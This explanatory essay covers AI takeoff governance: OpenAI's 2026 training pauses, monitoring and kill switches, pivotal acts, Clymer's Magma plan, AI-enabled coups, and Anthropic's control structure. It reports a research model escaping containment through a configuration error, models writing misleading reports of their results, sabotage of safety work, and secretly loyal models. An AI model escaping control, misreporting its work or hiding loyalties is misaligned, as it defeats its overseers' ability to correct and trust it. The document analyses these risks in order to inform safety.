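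On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score.) Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

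OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models above a certain level use tools. Automatic detectors check everything a model produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the work.

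The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If a project had to monitor all its research computing this way, the growth model with λ at 0.6 implies that its progress would slow by about 10%, a loss of more than a month each year. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because some research computing doesn't need this monitoring.

The second pause came a month later. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The monitoring worked fairly well. 北京商报 reported that it raised an alert within 15 minutes, which staff received three minutes later. But the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

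OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, though ChatGPT kept running. It abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened. That run had already penalised such escapes, but evidently not enough. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, and now runs without internet access. OpenAI announced this three weeks later, on 23 October.

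"Confident" is a weak test, and OpenAI has since tried to define a better one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, the company proposed that every major reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. It acknowledged that these would be hard to make as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure, which the company was still putting into practice. The team argues in writing that its training methods, isolation and monitoring are adequate. A colleague then writes a dissenting report identifying flaws, which the team must answer. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

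This is close to the system of vetoes that the Challenger comparison was meant to support, but all the reviewers are senior managers of the company that wants the run. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI employees made many of the decisions at each step of the July incident, including how quickly to resume.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an improved central system the company built for stopping its models, which covers every research job in which a model runs. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

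Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so the 35-second halt would be only about 1% of the total delay in a serious incident. In that hour, a system that works fifty times faster than a person could do more than a normal week's work. In at least one case, OpenAI no longer waits for a human decision. Training jobs stop automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

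Together the two pauses lasted 25 days and covered only part of the company's work. Even a complete stop of that length would use up little more than a quarter of a three-month lead. Over a year, the monitoring could use up more of the lead than that.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not pause when OpenAI did. In August it maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, 北京商报 reported, Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, but it did so in response to its own incidents.

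So companies can pause despite competition, but these pauses were easier than the one a project might need during a takeoff. The public knew about the break-in at Hugging Face, lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, and engineers could fix the immediate problem in weeks. A project would find it much harder to stop for three months because of a warning that only its staff had seen, with a rival three months behind.

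OpenAI has also added a clause under which it may change its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI promised to stay more protective even then. Still, if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to loosen their requirements. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since described pausing as a competitive disadvantage and called for limits that all developers share.

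### Can AI do the safety research?

Pauses would matter less if AI could speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. A project with a hundred thousand AI researchers could assign half of them to alignment. Davidson's commitment to prioritize reducing risk depends on this idea. OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

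Some safety work suits AI well because people can check the result. OpenAI is investing in automated attacks, in which its models continually test the isolation of its research systems. If an attack gets through, engineers can see the flaw and fix it. According to 卜, the company also wants AI agents to find and repair faulty training tasks, in which a model can earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

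Other safety work is much harder to check. During a takeoff, the worst failures may be ones that nobody has thought to measure or that the system hides.

Researchers have to interpret even reassuring test results. A model may behave well because it is safe or because it has recognised that it is being tested. In its new rules, OpenAI asks teams to track whether models recognise tests. Researchers also have to use judgment, rather than a score, to decide which dangers to look for next and how much evidence is enough.

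Judgement of this kind probably makes up more of safety research than of capabilities research, where a better test score or a cheaper training run usually shows whether a change worked. Suppose AI does the checkable part of any research ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed. Capabilities research would go about 5.3 times as fast if 90% of it is checkable, and safety research 1.8 times as fast if half of it is. In a six-month takeoff, capabilities would advance by more than two and a half years at the old pace, and safety by 11 months. More AI workers wouldn't close this gap, because people would still have to do the remaining work. The project would have to hold capabilities back, as Davidson's speed limits would.

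A project also has to trust the research its AI systems produce. In Epoch AI's invention test, both models wrote misleading reports of their results, although the subject was only a training method. A misaligned system working on safety would have a further reason to mislead people, because good safety research might expose it.

Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned system might put bugs into code to delay the work. They also point out that some training methods rely on one AI to judge another's behaviour. If the judge is misaligned, it can fail to report harmful behaviour it sees.

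A model that openly refuses a task would do much less damage than one that quietly does it badly. Staff can give a refused task to someone else, but quietly bad work may lead them to conclude that a good safety method doesn't work, or that a dangerous system is safe. Clymer and colleagues therefore advise developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Having people assess it instead will use up much of the time that automation saved. A project could use an older model that it trusts more, but then a weaker model would have to find the flaws in a stronger one.

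## What the first powerful system should be used for

Even if a project keeps its own system under control, a less careful rival may build a dangerous one a few months later. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called this the deployment problem in 2022. He compared it to a race through a minefield in which one mine can kill all the runners. A project that moves too fast may cause a disaster itself, and one that moves too slowly may fall behind a less careful rival.

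The problem remains even if safety takes little extra effort. Karnofsky imagines that a safe system takes only 10% more effort than an unsafe one. If ten developers reach that stage and each has an independent 90% chance of making the extra effort, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

A project with a powerful system could use it to stop everyone else by force, hand its research over to the system, try to arrange a pause, or put the system to work on defence and on persuading others of the danger. To compare these plans, imagine a project that is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Its staff think there is an 80% chance their new system is trustworthy and a 20% chance it is behaving well only until it gets an opportunity to act against them. They can check its code and most of its engineering, but they can't check its advice on strategy.

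### MIRI's chain of reasoning

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and worked backwards, asking at each step how the thing in question would most likely come about:

1. Humanity works out what a good long-run future would be and brings it about. Nobody knows enough to do this yet, and anyone who rushed would probably lock in terrible mistakes.
2. To learn enough, people need a stable period in which they can improve their judgement and solve the rest of the alignment problem.
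3. Before that, the period of acute danger from AI has to end, because people who make irreversible decisions under time pressure will probably get them wrong.
4. Ending the danger takes some new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get this technology in time is to have AGI carry out a fairly small set of specific science and engineering tasks.
6. The AGI should be a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities that those tasks require.
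7. Its developer needs to meet roughly the conditions on Yudkowsky's list, have enough of a lead to spend a long time on safety, and understand in detail how the system works inside.
8. To get that understanding, leading developers have to choose kinds of AI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

As MIRI's Rob Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, this list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. Some readers had taken it for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI wasn't trying to build AGI, and its research was about the last step.

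A chain like this can be the most likely route to success and still be unlikely. If the preferred option accounts for 70% of the good outcomes at each of five steps, the whole chain accounts for only 17% of them. MIRI acknowledged other routes and thought people should put some resources into them.

MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities to a minimum. Readers also mistook "minimal aligned" for "minimally aligned", as if developers should do as little safety work as possible before switching the system on. Capabilities should be kept to a minimum because each additional one is another thing that can go wrong. If each capability has an independent 5% chance of hiding a serious flaw, a system with three has a 14% chance of at least one serious flaw, and a system with twenty has a 64% chance.

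Bensinger wrote that a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than intended, so keeping the system weak was never meant to be the main protection. In the discussion under his post, somebody asked about a design with a known flaw that would appear only at larger scale, which would let developers stay safe by limiting computing power. The reply was that a project relying heavily on this would be in a really bad state. A system that never looks for solutions to problems its developers don't want solved would be better than one that looks and fails for lack of hardware.

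The demand for understanding is the furthest from current practice. MIRI wanted developers to be able to say which problem each part of the system was working on and why the parts were safe in combination, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen holes. Developers would also have to reject any change that made this impossible to explain. Today's developers train their models and then try to find out what the training produced. MIRI expected that aligning most systems built without this understanding would cause a delay of several years, if it was possible at all.

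The project in the example has four months and lacks both the lead and the understanding that MIRI's 2017 standards require, so by those standards it has already failed. The chain contains no instructions for a project in that position.

### Pivotal acts

The appeal didn't name the technology that would end the danger. Alignment researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a single large action that would end it by stopping anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AGI that builds microscopic machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend it. He chose it because it would take slightly more power than a real pivotal act, and because he thought every act he knew of would stay outside respectable political discussion.

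Yudkowsky also argues that no act weak enough to be safe would be sufficient. The act has to stop developers who don't want to be stopped and who are about as capable as the project's own staff. If the staff could do that without AGI, they could do it now. So they need a system that can do things they couldn't have worked out, and a system that powerful could kill everyone if it were misaligned. A safer use, such as having an AI post well-informed arguments on social media, wouldn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

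Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for a project that acts alone against determined opponents, but less so for a project that has help, because a court order can close a data centre without any superhuman engineering. One reader of the debate suggested that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a project has almost no political ability.

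Yudkowsky set a low standard because he thought the situation was desperate. He wrote that he would accept a system that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The system in the example would meet that standard by the staff's own estimate. But he also wanted any such confidence to be justified, and he would probably say that people who can't see how their system works aren't justified in putting the number at 80%.

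The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the main case against pivotal acts in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue roughly as follows:

1. AGI could cause human extinction if people don't align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

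Critch accepts the first two points, except that he would say "the world" lets the other projects continue. He denies that the third follows. He argues that well before AGI, a company will probably have systems that can do surprising things. It can show these to influential outsiders who have no stake in the race and didn't believe such things were possible. Those outsiders can help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

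The act would also be an attack. Critch's examples include wiping competitors' data, sending tiny robots to break their machines, and threatening to do either unless they shut down. Some of those machines would be in countries with nuclear weapons, whose governments might respond as they would to any other attack. The project would also be entrusting an enormous operation on other people's property to a system that might be deceiving it.

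Critch thinks even planning such an act does harm, years before anyone could carry it out. The project has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they will be bad at cooperating with outsiders and quick to suspect one another. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them. Their chief executive might wonder which of them would leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company, believing this served the greater good.

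Staff also change jobs, so rivals will hear about the plan. A rival that expects to lose its data centres in four months has a strong incentive to cut its safety work, steal the leader's weights or strike first, and the project would then have created the careless competitor it feared.

Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to shut down dangerous AI by force in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics without hurting anyone. But he objects to AI companies planning such shutdowns, which raises the question of who may authorise them.

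A commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts mostly know that it would be better if the United Nations handled the problem, but they don't believe anyone can persuade it to. The real disagreement seems to be about whether evidence will move governments. Critch expects it to, and his opponents think it won't, or won't in time.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes instead that many states and companies each carry out part of the change. He imagines an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries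 that refused.

Yudkowsky is right that the finished network would be about as coercive as his own example. It would also make mistakes. If it monitored ten million machines with a daily false alarm rate of one in a million, it would destroy ten harmless machines a day. But how the network is built matters too. If twenty governments build it over several years, they can find out about the false alarms while it is still small, and any of them can refuse to go on. Nobody gets that chance when a single project acts overnight. However, a process that takes several years is too slow if a rival is four months behind.

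### MIRI gives up on the plan

MIRI no longer expects its 2017 chain to come true. MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had long put more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, because a treaty's difficulties were so obvious. It then became even less hopeful about the technical work, while the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than it had expected.

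MIRI now wants an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments won't agree to one yet, its fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI thought even this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. Its researchers have since drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would let people keep using today's safe AI applications.

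MIRI still accepts the first three steps of the chain. It wants an end to the acute danger and then a long period for people to think, but it now hopes that governments, rather than an AGI, will provide both. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and let those people solve alignment.

One reader objected that MIRI was giving up on alignment science too early. Perhaps ten or twenty people had tried an original approach, the reader argued, and many of them shared similar assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard. Physicists likewise spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. The objection is fair about what researchers may discover in the next ten years, but it doesn't help a project that needs the discovery in four months.

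### Clymer's plan

Joshua Clymer, the first author of *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, wrote a plan for a developer that can't count on a treaty or on a solution to alignment. Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) concerns an imaginary company called Magma, which is within a few months of the leading developers. Its only aim is to prevent AI systems, or people who control them, from taking over. Clymer assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year. Magma's part of the story can end in three ways:

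- **Its researchers become obsolete.** Magma builds AI that can take over both its safety work and its further development.
- **It wins a long, coordinated pause.** The leading developers all stop for more than about four months.
- **It destroys itself as a competitor.** Magma slows down alone, lets others overtake it and spends what it has left on safety and on warning the world.

Clymer points out that Magma only needs to build an AI researcher that will take over the work of building a safe superintelligence and do it as well as people would have. That AI must be at least as trustworthy as the human developers together with the institutions that hold them to account. It must also be at least as capable as the developers in everything that matters for safety, including wisdom and foresight about the effects of its work. During a recovery phase after the handover, people might still discover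 that they had made a mistake and take back control.

The plan's most controversial advice is that Magma should build more capable systems about as quickly as it can until AI has made research on AI software about three times as fast. During this early period, safety work should slow Magma down by no more than about 5%. Clymer admits that this sounds reckless, but he argues that systems at that stage are not yet very dangerous, that nobody else would slow down if Magma did, and that a leading company has more money, influence and relevant models to study. He recommends that Magma spend most of its safety budget on preparing for later, above all on warning people, learning how to get reliable safety research out of AI, and very strong security.

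But a reckless company could follow this advice exactly while claiming to be as cautious as Magma. The two would differ only in what they did later, when slowing down would require the greatest sacrifice.

Clymer estimates that a threefold speed-up in software research would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about 1.7 times. If both figures are roughly right, at least one company has already passed the point where Clymer's argument for going at full speed stops applying.

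He offers three rules for the period after that point, and holds the last two only weakly. If a coordinated pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it. If it isn't, and Magma is unlikely to fall decisively behind, it should aim to hand over to AI. If Magma is already falling behind, it should drop out and use its influence while it still has some.

Under these rules, the project in the example should first try for a pause. It needs its rivals to agree, because a four-month pause would use up its whole lead. If they refuse, it should prepare to hand control to its system, but a system with a 20% chance of being treacherous isn't as trustworthy as the people it would replace.

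So the project should use its lead to learn more about the system. Suppose the staff have a three-month test that catches three-quarters of treacherous systems and never fails an honest one. If the system passes, the chance that it is treacherous falls from 20% to about 6%, and the project is still a month ahead. If it fails, which has a 15% chance of happening, the staff have one month to find another plan, but they know the system is treacherous and can show the result to their rivals and the government. Real tests are less reliable, since a very capable system may recognise that it is being tested. Even so, a project that skipped the test would be accepting more than three times the risk to save three months.

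Dropping out makes the least sense for a leader. One reader of Clymer's post thought that if a lagging developer quit, other companies would look at it "with confusion/pity and keep going". The same reader guessed that if the leader shut down because its AI had done something extremely dangerous, there was a 15% chance the other important players would listen. Another reader said the company shouldn't literally close, since it could do far more good by spending all its remaining money on safety research and lobbying.

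### Defence and persuasion

On the deployment problem, Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers and governments can together contain the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by limiting the damage. This approach doesn't depend on any single decision. The cautious ones need powerful AI of their own to carry it out, so he doesn't want them to leave the race.

Karnofsky thinks a project should urgently put a system to use once it is confident enough that the system is safe. The AI could find security holes and repair them before a hostile system exploits them. It could produce demonstrations of how AI goes wrong, which might convince other developers to slow down. Projects that don't trust each other could let their AIs inspect one another for signs of danger, with the inspectors built to report only what is relevant. If many people already use good AI, it will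 also be harder for a dangerous system of similar strength to make money or win allies.

Karnofsky warns that ordinary business incentives won't produce most of this. A company can profit from a system that merely seems to behave well, and shareholders might sue it for holding back one that could endanger the world.

In 2026 Anthropic tried something close to this with one dangerous skill. Its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April the company announced that it wouldn't release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its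 security. It had also found a flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. If partners find a thousand flaws a week and fix four hundred, they will have 15,600 unfixed ones after six months, and a better model will make the backlog grow faster. A project with a short lead therefore gains less than it might expect from a more capable system, because progress depends on how quickly its partners' engineers can work through the flaws.

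Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. OpenAI's Astra may have reached that class in about three months, though the two companies' categories may not match.

The period of restricted access was also short. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version with guardrails against cybersecurity use, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer.

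The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had turned up only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later, after the company and the government worked on the problem together.

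So a developer can't assume that it alone will decide who uses its system and when. Two weeks is an eighth of a four-month lead. The episode also bears on the argument between Critch and the believers in pivotal acts. A government acted on evidence about a powerful model within days of its release, faster than the pessimists would have predicted. But on Anthropic's account, it acted on thin evidence and against the wrong target.

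Glasswing falls far short of a pivotal act. Better software makes it harder for a thief or a rogue AI to break into computer systems, but it doesn't stop anybody from training a dangerous model on their own computers or protect people from an engineered pathogen. Yudkowsky would say that a world with excellent software can still end six months later. Karnofsky would have to reply that many partial measures add up, which is a much stronger argument if the takeoff lasts years rather than months.

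For the project in the example, though, this is the best place to start, because it requires the least trust in the system. The staff can give the system work that they or the partners can check, and they have to check it because a treacherous system could hide new weaknesses in its repairs. If it sabotaged one repair in a thousand, 10,000 repairs would contain ten back doors.

The project can do this work during its three-month test, and it can start talking to its rivals and the government in the first week instead of waiting for the result. Its most persuasive evidence may be its own estimate of a one in five chance that its best product is lying to it. Few would expect a company to announce that, whereas a claim to have built something extraordinary sounds like a sales pitch. If nobody has agreed to slow down by the fourth month, the rival will have a comparable system, and the project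 will have to decide about the handover using whatever it has learned from the test.

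## Who commands the project

Any project that has to decide within weeks whether to hand over to its own system needs somebody with the authority to decide. That authority can rest on three kinds of control:

- Legal control is the right, recognised by the courts, to give orders about the project. A company's directors and shareholders have it, within limits that governments set.
- Practical control is the ability to run, copy, change or switch off the system. It belongs to whoever has the passwords and can get into the data centre.
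- Control through loyalty exists when the system itself obeys certain people or refuses certain orders, whoever is at the keyboard.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days because the board couldn't run the company without its staff. If AI had been doing most of the work, the employees' threat would have given them much less leverage, and the outcome might have depended on whether the AI systems followed instructions from Altman or from the board.

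A fast takeoff makes all three kinds of control more important. The directors and officials in office when it starts may make every important decision before an election, a lawsuit or a shareholder vote can replace them. Anyone who uses the best system for a few days might gain an advantage that nobody can undo. Because the system helps train its successors, they may inherit its loyalties.

### The single veto

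Yudkowsky put trustworthy command first on his list of requirements. He expected the people in charge of the first AGI to end up with a veto over every later use of such technology. Yudkowsky reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The first usable AGI will be far weaker than a true superintelligence, because its builders will have given up capability to keep it safe and understandable.
2. It can't defend anyone against a superintelligence, so its operators have to stop everybody else from building one.
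3. It isn't good enough to watch other AGI projects discreetly while leaving them a lot of freedom, so the supervision has to be very intrusive.
4. It is then simpler and safer to run any further task on the first system than to let a second project do it.
5. Anything that needs superhuman science or engineering therefore needs the consent of the first system's commanders.

His examples include running human minds on computers, making people more intelligent, and building a better AGI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. If the commanders refused, most of the value of the future could be permanently lost. He imagined a universe in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth once decided, or voted, that minds on computers weren't real people, and he thought this could well be much worse than extinction. His mention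 of voting suggests he didn't think democratic control would solve the problem by itself.

The third and fourth steps are the most doubtful. If governments could reliably monitor the world's AI chips, they might forbid superintelligence and leave other projects free to do almost everything else. Yudkowsky answered that somebody would still hold a central veto. That is true, but a veto over one kind of dangerous project gives much less power than a veto over all advanced science.

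The argument also assumes that the first project remains the only one. If it has a three-month lead and does nothing to stop its rivals, there will soon be several projects under separate command, and nobody will have a veto over all of them. A successful pivotal act would create that veto, so anyone who favours such an act has to care a great deal about who would carry it out.

A veto doesn't have to be permanent either. Commanders change their minds, quarrel and die, and their successors can allow what they refused. The loss is permanent only if the commanders use the system to enforce their wishes indefinitely. A project could lower this risk by never giving its system an instruction that later commanders can't reverse.

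Giving each of several governments a veto has limited benefit because it blocks good proposals as well as harmful ones. If five governments must all agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving a harmful proposal, all five will approve it only once in 100,000 times. But if each has an independent 90% chance of approving a good proposal, the proposal will still be blocked 41% of the time. Yudkowsky was worried about good proposals being blocked.

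### The first project as a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note he describes as closer to work in progress. He starts from a first system that rapidly becomes superintelligent, whereas Yudkowsky starts from one that is weak and needs constant supervision.

A project that can align its AGI has to decide what to align it to. The most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including when the system's written rules are unclear or need changing. If the takeoff is large enough, the board then controls a superintelligence and, unless others act quickly, has a decisive strategic advantage. The project would in effect have become a world government, though nobody had set one up. The board might build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or prevent anyone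 else from developing superintelligence. It could also give the power back, but only if it chose to.

MacAskill thinks this depends on how fast the takeoff is, how long it continues and how little the project needs from outsiders. A company relying on economic growth alone would need an enormous takeoff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. That is about $67 billion a year, or very roughly one part in 1,800 of world output. To match everybody else's output, Anthropic would have to double about 11 times while the rest of the world did not grow. To do that within a six-month lead, it would have to double every 17 days. Nobody can build factories and power stations that fast, and the company would depend throughout on suppliers who could refuse to sell to it.

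Disarming the world might take less growth, but it would require extraordinary reliability in an operation the project couldn't rehearse. If a country had 200 nuclear warheads and the project could disable each one with an independent probability of 99%, the chance of disabling all of them would be only 13%, and on average two would be left. At 99.9% per warhead, the chance would rise to 82%.

A project backed by a powerful state would need a much smaller takeoff. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a project with the whole country's resources would need to triple its output relative to everyone else's, and it would start with an army. For much the same reason, MacAskill thinks a private company is the least likely project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more force, can watch it and can take it over. He expects a government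 would probably take the company over, in haste.

He would prefer a project that several democratic governments lead from the start, under an explicitly temporary arrangement that they would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By then, however, whoever controls the system may be strong enough to ignore the deadline. Training the system to stop taking orders from an authority whose term had run out would offer more protection than a clause in a treaty.

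MacAskill argues that avoiding one-person rule matters more than including every country. Replacing one ruler with a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while then including the rest of the world multiplies it by less than a hundred. A company board of seven is hardly better than a dictator by that measure, which leaves out the important fact that seven people can disagree and one of them can warn the public.

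### AI-enabled coups

The leader of a project, or of a government that uses its systems, could take over one country before trying to dominate any others. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI would make such a takeover easier, even in an established democracy.

The first is open loyalty to one leader. A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement may be legal and save money, so the process need not look like a conspiracy. The danger becomes obvious only when he gives an illegal order and nobody is left in the chain of command to refuse it.

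In the second case, the leaders of an AI project train a system to be secretly loyal to them, and it behaves normally until it has an opportunity to act on that loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. After a few generations of AI building AI, very few people might know where the loyalty came from.

The third is exclusive access. A few senior people at a company or in government keep the best system for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade people and break into computers. They could add to their power for months before doing anything that looks like a coup. Internal deployment makes this easier, especially if the company keeps "helpful-only" versions.

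All three routes remove an old protection against coups, the need for many people to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Companies have a similar protection because engineers can report a project or refuse to build it. Even a hundred thousand copies of an AI model wouldn't provide this protection, because if one copy is willing to help, the others almost certainly are too.

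A model's refusal is also less risky than an employee's for the person asking. An employee who refuses may tell somebody, but a leader with enough access to a model can reword the request, delete the record and try again. If the model complies with only 1% of such requests and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give the leader a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant pointed out that an attempted coup could lead to either a human takeover or a takeover by misaligned AI, although people sometimes treat the first as the alternative to the second. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily have other people control it while it did so. A misaligned system could then keep the power it had seized. The participant conceded that if the AI handed the power over, that would at least be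 evidence that alignment was working.

### Which checks could work in weeks

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to their best models. They also recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these checks would have to be set up well in advance to stop a coup within weeks.

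| Check | Which danger it addresses | Usefulness in a takeoff of a few months |
|---|---|---|
| Training the system to refuse to help anyone seize power | Open loyalty to one leader | Immediate, if the training works and nobody can use a version without it |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Hidden loyalty | Good only if auditors already have deep access |
| Equal access for several institutions | Exclusive access | Immediate once they have it, but slow to negotiate |
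| Requiring two people to approve sensitive uses | Exclusive access | A project could introduce it in days |
| Several suppliers for military systems | Hidden loyalty | None, unless the military has already bought from them |
| Lawsuits and new laws | All three | Very little |

An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 gives some idea of what an audit requires. Researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, failed. A leader who wants to keep a model's loyalty hidden therefore has good reason to let auditors only talk to the model. The experiment was easier than a real audit, because the teams knew there was something to find and nobody was trying to mislead them.

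A two-person rule requires few resources, and armed forces have long used it for nuclear weapons. It fails if both people conspire, or if one leader can replace the second person at will. It works better when the second person reports to someone other than the leader, such as an outside trustee. Sharing access with other institutions is the strongest defence against a leader who keeps a system to himself, but giving them their own copies of the weights creates more copies that could be stolen. Letting them use the model on the project's servers avoids that risk, though the project can then cut them off. Telling the public what the system can do would give more people a reason to demand such checks.

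### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, is the most detailed public description of who controls an AI company. According to the filing, two small groups share legal control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

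Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast this vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share follows the votes of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the share expires once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days. If only three were left, two people could outvote every other shareholder.

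The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity but will keep the voting rights. They could therefore pause development for safety without shareholders voting them out, but shareholders also couldn't remove them for recklessness.

Anthropic designed the trust for something like a takeoff. It wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures" when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees also get advance notice of certain important board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

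However, the trustees can't give orders to the staff. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, and act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a dangerous training run, they would have to find out about it, then persuade or replace directors. The directors would then have to overrule the executives, and the staff would have to obey. This could all happen in a few days if the trustees already knew what was happening. Finding out is probably the hardest step, because a decision to let Claude run more of the company's research might never come before the board as a formal action.

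Four of the trust's five seats are filled: by the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a serious weakness if they have to judge whether a model is safe, but matters less if the question is whether a chief executive is abusing his power. People with experience of large institutions may judge that better than most AI researchers.

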